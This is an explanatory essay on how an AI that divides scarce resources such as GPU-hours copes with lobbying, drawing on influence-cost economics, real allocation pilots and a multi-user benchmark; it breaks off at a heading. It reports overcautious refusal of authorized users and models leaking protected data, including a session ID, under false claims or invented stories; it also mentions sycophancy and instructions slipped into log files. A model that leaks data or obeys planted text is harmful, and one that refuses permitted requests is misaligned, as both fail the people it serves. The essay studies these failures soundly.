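# How an AI that allocates resources should handle lobbying from many people

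## An AI that divides resources among people who argue for their share

Organizations have to divide scarce resources, such as budgets, grant money, office space and time on expensive machines. The people who want a share seldom state their needs just once. They argue, flatter, complain and write again. Until recently they lobbied other people, but some organizations now hand part of these decisions to software, including large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People can also lobby an AI that reads their messages before it decides.

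The *allocator* is whoever decides how to divide the scarce resource, here usually an AI system. A *claimant* is a person or group that wants a share and can address the allocator. A *principal* is a person or body whose instructions the AI ought to follow. Somebody can be both a claimant and a principal, like a head of department who applies to a fund whose rules she wrote, but most claimants are not principals, and wanting a share doesn't give them the right to instruct the AI. *Influence activity* is anything a claimant does to move the decision in their own favour, whether or not it informs the allocator. The term implies no blame, and it covers an honest report of a broken machine as well as a gift to the person deciding.

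### Four team leads and 1,000 GPU-hours

Suppose a research institute has 1,000 GPU-hours to allocate each week. A GPU-hour is one hour of use of a graphics processing unit, the chip that does most of the computation in training and running AI models. Some projects may produce results in several years, while others have results due this month. Each week an AI decides how many hours to shift from long-term to short-term work. Four team leads write to it beforehand. Two want a large shift, and two want a small one or none. The total is fixed, so each hour the AI gives to the work one pair favors comes from the work the other pair favors. The director, who wrote the AI's instructions, is its principal, and the four leads are claimants.

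If the director closed the inbox to stop the lobbying, the AI would have to decide without relevant information. A lead knows that a run crashed on Tuesday, that a deadline has slipped by two weeks, or that pausing an experiment now would waste the 300 hours already in it. Usage logs record some of this, but only the people asking know much of the rest.

A fixed schedule runs into the same difficulty. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in their chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), list reasons why business partners cannot write a contract that covers every case. Nobody foresees everything that may happen, responding when a need arises is often cheaper than planning for every possibility, and ordinary language leaves room for dispute. Milgrom and Roberts had firms and their suppliers in mind, but a schedule for GPU-hours has the same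 gaps. Somebody has to use judgement to fill those gaps, and people lobby whoever does.

Milgrom and Roberts call the resulting losses *influence costs*, and they include more than bad decisions. At the institute, a lead who spends Thursday polishing an appeal has lost a day of research. If the appeal works and the hours go to the weaker project, the institute also loses the better use of those hours. Forms, quotas and limits on contact can keep the lobbying down, but they take time too and keep some facts from the allocator. The institute can't count on a shrewder allocator to end the lobbying, since economists' models predict it even where the allocator sees through it.

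The allocator should listen to the leads for their stake in the decision as well as for facts. Their staff, their deadlines and sometimes their jobs depend on it, and the hours are partly meant to serve what they want. An allocator that never heard from them would also find it hard to notice its mistakes, since the people who lose out are usually the first to spot them.

### Informing the allocator and merely moving it

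Some lobbying gives the AI relevant information. A project lead who says "Our run stopped at 80 per cent and needs 120 hours to finish" is making a claim about need, which the AI should take into account if it is true. Other lobbying can sway the decision but has no bearing on which project deserves the hours. For example, a lead may tell the AI that it is the fairest scheduler the institute has ever had, send the same request five times, or hint at a complaint to the director.

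A message informs to the extent that it changes what a careful reader should believe about the merits of the claim. Any further effect it has on the allocation comes from the push alone. Suppose the stopped run justifies a shift of 120 hours, and the lead adds three sentences of praise when reporting it. If the AI then shifts 180 hours, the extra 60 are due to the praise. Nothing in the decision would reveal this, because the AI can cite the stopped run, which is a good reason for a shift.

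Most real messages are mixed in this way, so an allocator that discarded anything containing flattery or a threat would also lose relevant facts, such as the report of the stopped run. The distinction is less sharp than the example suggests. A lead who writes five times may be more desperate than one who writes once, so persistence is weak evidence of need. It stops being evidence once the other leads notice that persistence works, because sending another email takes almost no effort.

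An allocator that listens to claimants can go wrong in at least three ways. The first is *favouritism*, which means giving a claimant more because of who they are or their tie to the allocator, rather than the merits of their claim. An AI could favour a famous laboratory, or a lead whose name suggests a particular group. The second is yielding to flattery and pressure. In language models, this goes with a well-known weakness called *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or please the person in the conversation at the expense of accuracy or the task. The third is rewarding the better persuader. Claimants may differ in their ability to argue for reasons unrelated to the strength of their claims, which is called a *persuasion asymmetry*. The allocator can then give the hours to the wrong team even if everyone is polite and truthful. For example, a lead who writes fluent English and has twenty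 years' practice at winning funding may beat one who has a better project but describes it badly.

### Where AI already has a hand in awards

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, presented an animated avatar named Diella as a member of his cabinet. Diella is the most famous AI allocator so far, though it has allocated little. Rama promised that tenders, in which firms bid for public contracts, would be "100% incorruptible", as Shehu (2026) recalls in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*. The bidders are claimants, and Albanian officials have a long history of taking bribes from them. Rama said in the Tirana Times that Diella would be immune to bribery, intimidation and favouritism. In its first address to parliament, the avatar said it had "no personal ambition or interests", as Semini (2025) reported in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*.

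Diella has less legal standing than its title suggests. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* quotes the decree of 19 September 2025, under which Rama "assumes responsibility" for setting up and running the virtual ministry. Diella began as an assistant that helped citizens find documents on a government website, and in February 2026 Shehu described it as still technically a chatbot. An IT expert Shehu interviewed knew of no public evidence that it had begun making decisions on its own.

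The plans have since become more definite, but in late 2026 officials still award Albania's contracts, and the system that would let an AI judge the bids does not yet exist. In September 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set a goal of bringing AI into public procurement by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. On 17 November Rama announced that the government was ready to start building the new electronic system. Diella would oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, but people would still make the decisions, according to the agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Rama also promised a second avatar, Gjoni. In Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*, he looks forward to a time when the two have much more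 control over the process and losing bidders can check its records sheet by sheet.

Rama's promise also rests on the doubtful assumption that nobody can corrupt a process if the software running it cannot take bribes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials of the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. As of August nobody had been indicted, the inquiry was still open, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. Even so, the case shows how a bidder who cannot bribe the AI could still try to bribe the people who write its instructions, choose its data or run its servers.

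Research funders have gone further in practice because they have so many applications to review. Applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder, rose by more than 80 per cent over seven years while the number of grants it made halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. The funder is opening data on up to 2,000 proposals to find out whether generative AI could reduce reviewers' workload.

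The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona already uses AI to help reject grant proposals. Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer write that in the foundation's pilot, an algorithm looks for immature proposals before they reach expert reviewers and suggests their removal to a human overseer. *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that in one round of biomedical grants, three AI models trained on past applications flagged 122 of 714 proposals as having little chance. Two people reviewed these and put 46 back, which left 76 rejected. Of the 638 that went on to specialist review, 34 won funding.

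The reviewers thus overruled the AI on more than a third of the proposals it flagged, so the human check made a real difference. But they checked only flagged proposals, which left the later expert review to catch weak ones that the models had let through. People also still choose the winners. Under the "la Caixa" Foundation's guidelines for a separate 2026 call in healthcare research, outside experts score each proposal, and a committee of eight to twelve people interviews the finalists and makes the selection. AI checks the experts' reports for errors and helps compile feedback. The interview also lets the committee judge how well project leaders defend their projects, which shows that human allocators reward persuasion too, sometimes on purpose.

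Applicants to the "la Caixa" foundation can lobby its screening algorithm only through their proposals, and they can study what past winners wrote. A model that learned from successful applications may come to favour proposals that resemble them, and established laboratories with professional grant writers will find that resemblance easiest to produce. The published figures are not enough to tell whether this happened in Barcelona. *AI assisted pre screening of biomedical research proposals* reports that the foundation was exploring ways for rejected applicants to seek redress as it moved from the pilot to systematic use.

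Other tests give reason to keep people in charge for now. Thelwall (2026) had several medium-sized language models score fellowship applications made to a Swedish medical research funder in 1994, and their scores correlated only weakly with those of peer reviewers. That is a poor result, but the models were far from the strongest available, and expert reviewers often disagree among themselves ("la Caixa" sends a proposal to a fourth reviewer when the first three are far apart and the gap could matter). In Spain's Neotec scheme, which supports young technology companies, an AI scored the social impact of the 2025 applications only after officials had made the formal funding decisions, so its scores could not affect who got funded. Apolitical's *The Neotec shadow experiment* attributes this timing to legal and fairness concerns.

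Unlike the AI at the institute, none of these systems talks with its claimants before deciding. The closest real case is a small office shop at the AI company Anthropic, where one of the company's Claude models set prices and discounts while customers haggled with it.

### A model trained to please one user

Developers usually train language models to please one user at a time. They first train a model to predict text, then train it further on sample exchanges in which a user asks for something and the model replies. After that they commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to turn these judgements into a single score, and the developers adjust the main model until its answers score higher. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that both the format of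 the exchanges and the score assume one person with one set of wishes. When several people use the same model, the software usually pastes their messages, labelled by name, into the single slot meant for "the user". This suits a tutor or a coding assistant but not an allocator, because the AI can please the lead who is writing at the moment only at the expense of the two who want the opposite.

A little notation shows what is missing. With one user, every possible action *a* has a single value *u*(*a*), and the model should pick the action for which that value is highest. With four leads there are four values, *U*₁(*a*) to *U*₄(*a*), and a shift of 200 hours raises two of them and lowers the other two. Yang and colleagues write the allocator's task as choosing the action that makes the weighted sum

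*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + *w*₃*U*₃(*a*) + *w*₄*U*₄(*a*)

as large as possible, within whatever limits an explicit policy sets. Each weight *w* fixes how much one lead's interests count. The weights have to come from outside, from the director or from a rule, and training on a single score does not supply them. (The sum also leaves out anything the institute values that no lead happens to want, so a director would probably add a term for that.)

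A model without such a rule still has to produce an answer, and Yang and colleagues suspect that it may favour "assertive wording" or whichever role appears most often in the text. They infer this from how developers train models and do not measure it directly. If they are right, a lead at the institute who wrote six forceful messages a week would raise her own weight, which the director would never have agreed to.

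## Why people lobby even a decision maker they cannot fool

Suppose the director fixes the weakness that Yang and colleagues suspect by giving the AI explicit weights for the four leads' interests, and the AI keeps to them however forcefully anyone writes. It also refuses bribes, ignores flattery, and accounts for how much each lead tends to exaggerate. Economists who study organizations have concluded that the leads would still lobby, because their incentive comes from what they stand to gain.

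Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, traces the incentive to employment contracts, which seldom compensate an employee for everything that happens after she joins. If she could change jobs without losing anything, she could leave when a decision went against her. Because she can't, her managers' decisions can leave her better or worse off, and she will spend working time trying to sway them. The team leads are in this position, since none of them can move a half-finished project to another institute's machines. Milgrom proposes limiting managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a great deal to the people affected and very little to the organization. Choosing which of two equally good projects runs first is such a decision, because the leads may fight hard over it while the institute gains almost nothing from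 getting it right.

### Three kinds of influence cost

Some costs of giving anyone the power to decide come from defects in the person. Milgrom and Roberts, in their chapter in Alt and Shepsle, mention managers who interfere because they think they are paid to interfere, and officials who promote a protégé or take bribes. An organization can reduce these costs by choosing honest and wise people and giving them reasons to care about results. Rama's promise of an incorruptible Diella was about costs like these. But influence costs arise even when the authority is incorruptible and clever enough not to meddle without good reason.

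The most visible influence cost is effort. Candidates for promotion polish their credentials when they could be doing their current jobs, and employees spend hours finding out what is on the agenda and how it might affect them. Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, gives an example from IBM. In 1984 the company took away much of its personal computer division's autonomy. The division's head then regularly spent several days a week at headquarters in Armonk, New York, seeking approval for his plans, while others ran the division's offices in Florida.

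Lobbying also makes decisions worse, since people who want a particular outcome distort what they report or hold some of it back. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of US military spending. Congress depends on the armed services for information and knows that they may slant it. But a request for money can reflect rivalry between the services, an officer's ambition and a real threat at once, and Congress cannot separate them. Even if Congress understood everybody's motives, it would still have to guess what they knew.

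The remaining loss comes from the rules that keep lobbying down. A university that makes each of its schools live on its own income gives them less reason to raid one another's budgets, but it also blocks some transfers that would have been worth making. Milgrom and Roberts count these losses as influence costs because the rules would be inefficient if lobbying were not a problem. So an organization can lose a lot to lobbying even when an outsider would see very little of it.

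Milgrom and Roberts illustrate the argument with a takeover. In late 1980 the conglomerate Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston paid its key people large bonuses tied to production. Within a year it had lost 34 per cent of its managers, 25 per cent of its exploration staff and 19 per cent of its production staff. A Tenneco executive explained that the group had to "ensure internal equity" in pay. Milgrom and Roberts think it most likely that head office misjudged what it could cut and that lobbying also played a part, since employees elsewhere in the group may have envied Houston's bonuses. Before the purchase those employees had nobody to complain to, because nobody at Tenneco could change what Houston paid. The case fits the theory well, but it is only one case, and the effects of lobbying can't be separated from those of head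 office's mistake.

### Why the allocator cannot simply ignore lobbying

A decision maker could ignore all attempts at influence and, if that does not stop people, punish them for trying. Milgrom and Roberts assume that organizations already do this wherever they can. Their theory concerns the remaining cases, in which this policy fails because the decision maker will later have a good reason to abandon it.

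They give the example of a firm that wants its staff to work hard and announces that it will promote the most productive worker. By the time the post falls vacant, the staff have already done the work, and the firm does best by promoting whoever looks most qualified for the new job. The staff expect this, so they spend part of their time trying to look qualified. Economists call such a policy dynamically inconsistent because it is the best one to announce, but the decision maker would rather do something else when the time comes to apply it.

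The same thing happens at the institute if the director tells the AI to set the week's allocation from the usage logs on Monday and to disregard anything the leads send afterwards. On Wednesday a lead writes that her main run has crashed and that she cannot use 200 of her hours before the weekend. Those hours go to waste if the AI follows its instruction, so the institute gains if it reads the message and moves them. But then all four leads know that a message on Wednesday can change the allocation. Because the AI makes sensible exceptions like this one, the leads find it hard to believe that it will disregard what they send, and the next message may be less candid.

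The director would need a *commitment*, a decision rule fixed in advance that nobody can change after the lobbying. Milgrom and Roberts argue that a central authority cannot make one while it keeps the right to intervene when that would help. Organizations find partial substitutes. Powell mentions executives who overload their diaries so that nobody can reach them, and decisions handed to sticklers whom it is pointless to lobby. An AI can read every message it receives, so by default it is easier to lobby than a busy manager, although its owners may also find it easier to bind to a rule.

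### How claimants slant evidence that the allocator discounts

The argument so far explains why the allocator keeps listening, but not why the leads exaggerate to an allocator that knows they are exaggerating. Powell explains this with a little algebra, using a model of two managers and two decisions in which one manager sometimes controls both. Gibbons (2009), in *Inside Organizations*, has a simpler version in which one person lobbies a decision maker who wants only to get the decision right. The institute's AI resembles this decision maker, except that four people are lobbying it.

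Let *s* be the right number of hours to move this week from long-term to short-term work, measured in hundreds of hours above or below the usual number. Nobody knows *s* exactly. The AI sees a body of evidence *x*, made up of logs, forecasts and the leads' reports, which the leads can tilt. Lead 1 tilts it by an amount *m*₁, her slant, and the others by *m*₂, *m*₃ and *m*₄. A slant need not be a lie. In Powell's own example, a manager alters the wording of some questions put to consumer focus groups, and a lead could do something similar by choosing which runs to include in a forecast. Honest error adds some noise, *e*. The evidence is therefore

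*x* = *s* + *m*₁ + *m*₂ + *m*₃ + *m*₄ + *e*.

The AI knows roughly what each lead wants, so it can work out how far each will slant. It subtracts the slants it expects. Richard Cyert and James March gave this discount the name *interpretive adjustment* in a book of 1963 that both Powell and Gibbons quote. What remains is a fair reading of *s* with some noise in it, and since part of any unusual reading is likely to be noise, the AI moves only part of the way from the usual number towards it. Its decision is

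*d* = φ × (*x* − expected slants),

where φ is the *weight on the evidence*, the distance the decision moves when the evidence moves by one unit. For a decision maker who wants to be right on average, the best weight is the variance of *s* divided by the variance of *s* plus the variance of the noise. If the evidence is very noisy φ is close to 0, and if it is almost free of noise φ is close to 1.

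A lead's target for the decision differs from *s* by *b*, her disagreement with the allocator. Her stakes, *k*, are how much she minds missing that target. She loses *k*/2 times the square of the gap between the decision and her target. She also loses half the square of her slant through the lobbying itself. The slant is squared because Powell assumes that lobbying displaces a person's least important work first. She loses little by spending an hour on a misleading chart if she would otherwise have tidied files, but by the tenth hour she is neglecting her research.

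Now consider a lead who is deciding whether to slant a little more. One extra unit of slant moves the decision by φ, because the AI's discount depends on the slant it expects and it cannot see the slant she actually chooses. The move is worth *k* × φ × (her expected distance from her target) to her. The AI's discount is correct on average, so the decision is right on average, and her expected distance from her target is just *b*. The extra unit costs her *m*, the slant she has already reached. She stops when the cost has caught up with the gain, which happens at

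*m* = *k* × *b* × φ,

or stakes times disagreement times the weight on the evidence. The slant is zero only if one of the three is zero. The AI's shrewdness does not appear in the formula at all.

Gibbons explains why every outcome involves lobbying. If the decision maker believed that nobody was slanting the evidence, she would stop discounting it, and the first person to slant it would get the full benefit. She therefore has to discount the evidence, which gives people another reason to slant it, because she will also mark down anyone who doesn't.

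### The four leads in numbers

Let *s* and the noise both have a variance of 1, so that the weight on the evidence is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Each lead has stakes of 1. Two leads want the AI to move 50 hours more than is right for the institute and two want it to move 50 hours fewer, so each lead's disagreement is 0.5. Each lead then slants by 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25 hours, and loses half of 0.25 squared, about 0.031, by doing so.

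The four slants cancel out, two against two. Even if they did not, the AI would subtract them, and its decision would be as good as if none of the four leads had lobbied. Noise still causes mistakes. If the institute loses half the square of any mistake, the average loss from noise is 0.25. The four leads' efforts add 4 × 0.031 ≈ 0.125, which is a third of the total loss of 0.375, without changing the decision.

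A lead who notices this might decide to report her need honestly. The AI would still subtract the 25 hours of exaggeration it expects from her, so it would underestimate her need by 25 hours and set the decision 12.5 hours further from what she wants. She would save 0.031 in effort but lose 0.070 on the decision. In this model, honesty leaves her worse off even though the AI is behaving sensibly, because it cannot know that she has stopped exaggerating.

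The AI and a lead also arrive at the slant of 25 hours if the AI starts by trusting her. Suppose it takes her at her word and reads the other three leads correctly. Her best slant is then 20 hours. When the AI learns to expect 20 and subtracts it, her best slant rises to 24, and when it expects 24, her best slant rises to 24.8. The increases shrink as the slant approaches 25, where the AI expects exactly what she does and she has no reason to change.

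Better evidence is not a cure either. Powell finds that claimants lobby more when the evidence is more precise, because the decision maker then leans on it more. In the institute's case the effect is large enough to cancel the benefit of the precision:

| Variance of the noise | Weight on the evidence | Slant of each lead | Loss from imperfect decisions | Loss from lobbying | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
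| No usable evidence | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.031 | 0.406 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.281 | 0.406 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

When the evidence has no noise, the AI always makes the right decision, but the institute is no better off than it would be with no evidence, because the leads' slanting uses up the whole benefit. The institute gains more from precise data when its leads want roughly the same thing. If each lead wanted only 10 hours more or fewer than is right, the total loss from lobbying would never exceed 0.02, and every improvement in the evidence would leave the institute better off.

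### What the slanting model leaves out

Powell assumes that a slant shifts the evidence without making it less reliable, so the allocator can subtract it. He points out that this rules out the damage to decisions that Milgrom and Roberts describe, which arises when the facts are too tangled for anyone to sort out. The assumption looks doubtful for an AI that reads prose. An allocator can easily subtract 25 hours from a forecast, but it will find it much harder to correct a three-page email in which one paragraph leaves out an awkward result and another is a little too gloomy. When the allocator can't remove the slant cleanly, the loss from bad decisions rises above 0.25.

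In the model, the allocator also discounts reports by exactly the right amount, but a language model trained to please its users may not discount them at all. At the institute, the slants cancel out, so they would not distort the allocation even if the AI took every report at face value. If three leads pulled one way and one the other, the same AI would on average shift about 12.5 hours too many towards the majority, even if it favoured no one.

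In the main model, the claimants know no more about *s* than the allocator does when they choose their slants. This is false at the institute, where a lead knows on Tuesday that her run has crashed. In an appendix, Powell analyzes a version in which each manager privately knows part of the truth. The slant still equals stakes times disagreement, as in the main model with a weight of 1, so private knowledge does not remove the incentive to slant. He prefers the main model because games with private knowledge usually have several possible outcomes, and the theory does not determine which one will occur.

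Lobbying may also help by bringing out facts. Someone who wants to persuade a decision maker has to be credible, and may have to learn the subject to manage it. Rival claimants may also expose each other's omissions. The model leaves out both benefits. Powell suggests that if studying a problem also makes it easier to slant information about it, an organization could settle into either of two patterns. In one, the decision maker expects a lot of lobbying and relies heavily on what she hears, and people investigate and slant a great deal. In the other, she expects little lobbying and relies little on what she hears, so people do neither.

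It also treats the decision as happening once, whereas the institute's AI allocates hours every week and could compare last month's forecasts with what the projects used. Powell leaves repeated dealings for future research, but he thinks they might make people behave better over small decisions and help less with very important ones, where the temptation is greater. The effort needed to slant an appeal might also differ. Powell had in mind managers who write their own appeals, and a lead whose own AI drafts them needs much less effort to exaggerate by each extra hour.

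A neutral allocator may attract more lobbying than a colleague with an interest in the result. Powell considers giving the decision to an unbiased but uninformed person at headquarters, and expects this might produce good decisions "at the cost of high levels of influence activities". A manager who controls a decision has no need to lobby anyone about it, but once a neutral outsider takes over, everyone with a stake has someone to lobby. An AI brought in because it has no stake is in the same position as the person at headquarters.

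### A contest for a fixed prize

In Powell's model the allocator has something to learn from the evidence, but sometimes there is hardly anything to learn. Suppose an AI has 100 spare GPU-hours to divide among four equally good projects, and it divides them according to how hard each project's lead argues. Economists have studied such contests since the 1960s under the name of rent-seeking, at first mostly as a fault of governments that hand out tariffs and monopolies. Milgrom and Roberts object to this focus on governments because they think any central authority that can hand out gains, in a state or a firm, will attract people who spend resources to get them.

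Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys the mathematics. The usual formula comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who proposed it in 1980. If *n* claimants put in efforts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the first receives the share

*x*₁ʳ / (*x*₁ʳ + *x*₂ʳ + … + *x*ₙʳ).

The formula can give a claimant's chance of winning the whole prize or, as here, the fraction she gets. The exponent *r* measures how strongly the allocator responds to effort. At *r* = 0, everybody gets an equal share regardless of effort. At *r* = 1, shares are proportional to effort, so a lead who doubles her effort while the other three keep theirs the same raises her share of the hours from 25 to 40 per cent. At *r* = 0.2, the same doubling raises her share only to about 28 per cent.

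Each lead adds effort until another unit of it costs as much as it brings in. Measure effort by its cost in GPU-hours and call the prize *V*. When all *n* leads are putting in the same effort *x*, a small increase by one of them raises her share at the rate *r*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*). Multiplying by *V* and setting the result equal to 1, the cost of a unit of effort, gives

*x* = *r*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*²,

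and the *n* leads together spend *r*(*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize.

With *r* = 1, four leads together spend the equivalent of 75 per cent of the hours being allocated. Each spends the equivalent of 18.75 hours to get 25, which she would have got if nobody had written. At *r* = 0.2 they spend 15 per cent in total, and each has a net gain of 21.25 hours instead of 6.25. Among equal leads, the allocator's responsiveness changes how much they waste on lobbying but not how the hours are divided.

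Corchón derives the formula for values of *r* up to 1, and it fails for some higher values. With four claimants and *r* above 4/3, total spending under the formula would exceed the prize, so each claimant would do better to stay out.

Adding claimants raises the total spent on lobbying, even though each one spends less. At *r* = 1, two claimants together spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend 90 per cent. In Corchón's account, people enter the contest until it brings them no more than ordinary work would. With a prize of 100 hours and *r* = 1, four people will compete if ordinary work would bring each of them the equivalent of 6.25 hours, and ten will if it would bring them only 1 hour. An AI with an inbox open to the whole institute might therefore attract many more contestants than the four leads it started with.

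These figures assume that the claimants are equally skilled, that they value every extra hour alike, and that their efforts produce nothing useful. Dickson et al. report that participants in laboratory contests routinely spend more than the formula predicts. They suggest that people fight hard for a small prize because each addition to it means a lot, but may spend less than the formula implies when the prize is large. Effort can also be useful, and Corchón covers contests in which it adds to the value of the prize. A grant applicant who improves her experiment in order to win has not wasted her time. Repeated emails about the same crashed run are less likely to be useful.

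For an AI, the least certain number is *r*. Nobody at the institute chose it. It depends on how the model responds to length, repetition and force, and it may differ between leads if some write better than others. The director could write "divide the hours on merit" in the instructions and still have an allocator with an *r* well above zero. The leads would probably discover this before she did, since they see which messages get results.

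## Whose requests carry authority

The director might try to curb the lobbying by telling the AI to obey only people authorized to instruct it. The four leads have no general authority to do so, but the AI still needs to read their messages. Before it weighs a message, it therefore has to determine who sent it and on which subjects, if any, the sender may instruct it.

Suppose one of the leads also looks after the machines. On Tuesday she writes that the AI must keep one rack free on Friday for repairs, that her project ought to get 200 more hours, and that her main run crashed overnight. The first is an instruction, which the AI should follow because the director put her in charge of repairs, making her a principal on that subject. Her request for 200 hours is a claim from an interested party, which the AI should consider but has no duty to grant. The crash is evidence for her request if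 it happened, which the AI can check in the usage logs.

An AI that mistakes claims for instructions will give hours to whoever writes "you must". If it mistakes evidence for instructions, it will obey a line such as "allocate 300 hours to this project" that somebody slips into a log file. If it mistakes instructions for claims, it will argue with the director over her own rules. The AI can't reliably tell instructions from claims by their wording, because leads can phrase claims as orders and directors often phrase orders as polite questions.

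### Weights, and the limits around them

Yang and colleagues propose that the AI maximize a weighted sum, multiplying each user's value *U* by a weight *w*, but choose only from *F*, the set of actions an explicit policy allows. Two kinds of rule define *F*. Under a rule of precedence, the AI may not satisfy one person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from somebody with more authority. Under a rule of access, it may reveal private information only to people the policy authorizes.

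The AI should apply the director's restriction before it compares the weighted sums. Suppose it can shift 0, 100 or 200 hours this week, and the weighted sums for these options are 5, 8 and 9. The director has ruled that no more than 150 hours may move in a week, so the AI excludes 200 and picks 100. It should still pick 100 even if the two leads who want a large shift became so keen that the sum for 200 hours rose to 90.

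The example also shows the difference between authority and weight. The director has authority over the rule, but if she runs no project, her own interests may have no weight in the division. The leads' interests have weight, although none of them can change the rule. Yang and colleagues blur this difference by treating every user as a principal, but an allocator has to keep it clear.

If the AI inferred the weights from the messages instead of taking them from the director, the leads would lobby over the weights too. Fixing the weights is not quite enough, because a lead who describes every lost hour as twice as bad as it is doubles her *U*, which affects the sum just as doubling her *w* would. The director therefore also has to define what counts as a gain, perhaps finished runs or deadlines met, so that the leads can't set the scale themselves.

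### How well models follow a stated hierarchy

Yang and colleagues built Muses-Bench, a set of tests of whether models can follow policies of this kind, and ran 26 models on it. The users in the tests are invented employees, each with a job title, a temperament and an authority level from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive.

In the instruction test, a model receives requests from between two and ten users at once. A chief executive might order a halt to new development while an engineer asks to continue and to post updates on a personal blog. The model lists the requests it accepts and those it refuses, and a score called F1 compares its list with the correct one:

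F1 = 2 × (correct requests accepted) / (all requests accepted + all requests it should have accepted).

If a model should accept four requests and accepts five, three of them correctly, it scores 2 × 3 / (5 + 4), or about 67 per cent. Accepting everything or refusing too much lowers the score. A separate set of cases tests whether the model carries out the accepted requests, using conditions a program can verify, such as a 100-word limit.

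In the access test, the model guards something confidential, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. Other users try to see it too, sometimes by falsely claiming authorization, applying pressure or playing a role. The privacy score is the share of unauthorized users who learn nothing, and the utility score is the share of authorized users who get what they asked for. In the remaining test, the model must find a meeting time that suits everyone who has to attend. In half the cases, the participants reveal some of their constraints only when the model asks.

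These are the scores of six of the models, out of 100:

| Model | Choosing the right requests (F1) | Privacy | Utility | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 96.9 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

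The best models almost always pick the right requests, and the worst hardly ever do. Newer models are not reliably better. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5 on choosing requests, while its successor GPT-5.2 scored 57.1, mostly because it left out more than half of the requests it should have accepted. Gemini-3.5-Flash scored about 18 points below Gemini-3-Flash. A director who upgrades her allocator would therefore have to retest whether it correctly identifies who is in charge.

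Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Claude-Haiku-4.5 fell from 86 to 62 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Sol from 94 to 87. As a control, Yang and colleagues reran the cases on four of the models with a single user. The results only partly support the explanation that rival requests confuse the models. Qwen3-30B improved by 11 points on the cases taken from conflicts, but Claude-Sonnet-4.5 got worse. Even with one user, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 scored about 21 points lower on those cases than on the cases taken from agreements, so for this model the tasks in the conflict set may have been harder.

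Spelling out the hierarchy more carefully did not reliably help. Yang and colleagues gave the same four models a register of everyone's verified identity, role and authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B gained about 7 points, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 lost about 6, and the changes for the other two were too small to distinguish from chance. A clear policy is still worth writing because people need a rule to check the allocator against, but the director can't assume the AI will apply it correctly just because it is in the prompt.

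### Keeping confidences and refusing too much

Leads will sometimes tell the AI things they don't want their rivals to know, such as that an experiment is failing or a colleague is ill. If the AI passes these on, leads will tell it less in future. Models often keep a secret at first and reveal it later. Claude-Sonnet-5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. The older Claude-Sonnet-4.5's score fell from 98.6 to 77.8 between its first and last replies, and by the end it had leaked something in 36 per cent of the conversations. In one transcript, Claude-3.5-Haiku repeatedly refused a user access to a vault, but then responded to an invented story by giving out the session ID it was supposed to protect.

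A model can also get a high privacy score by being unhelpful. GPT-5.6-Sol leaked almost nothing, but it served authorized users only 60 per cent of the time. Much of this caution seems to come from having other people in the conversation. When Yang and colleagues removed the other speakers, GPT-5.2 served authorized users in 99.5 per cent of cases, up from 60.3 per cent. However, the presence of other users also reduced GPT-5.2's leaks. It leaked in 32 per cent of conversations when it was alone with an attacker and in none when legitimate users were there too. Claude-Sonnet-4.5, by contrast, leaked more when legitimate users were present. Testing either model with one user therefore would not predict how it behaves with four.

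The meeting results also suggest that keeping track of several people is hard in itself. Success rose by 15 to 32 points when a single organizer spoke for everyone, even though the participants and calendars were the same.

Muses-Bench tests whether a model obeys a stated hierarchy, not whether it divides resources fairly under lobbying. In each instruction case, the correct answer follows from the authority levels and an overall objective in the prompt. The institute's four leads have equal rank, so an allocator cannot use rank to decide between them. The meeting test gives users equal weight, but they are looking for a time that suits them all, and nobody gains from another's loss. Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of combining people's preferences to future work. A model that scored 100 on all three tests could still give the most hours to the lead who writes best. But a model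 that scored badly would probably be unsafe as an allocator, since it could not be trusted to apply even the director's cap.

### What the developers' rules provide

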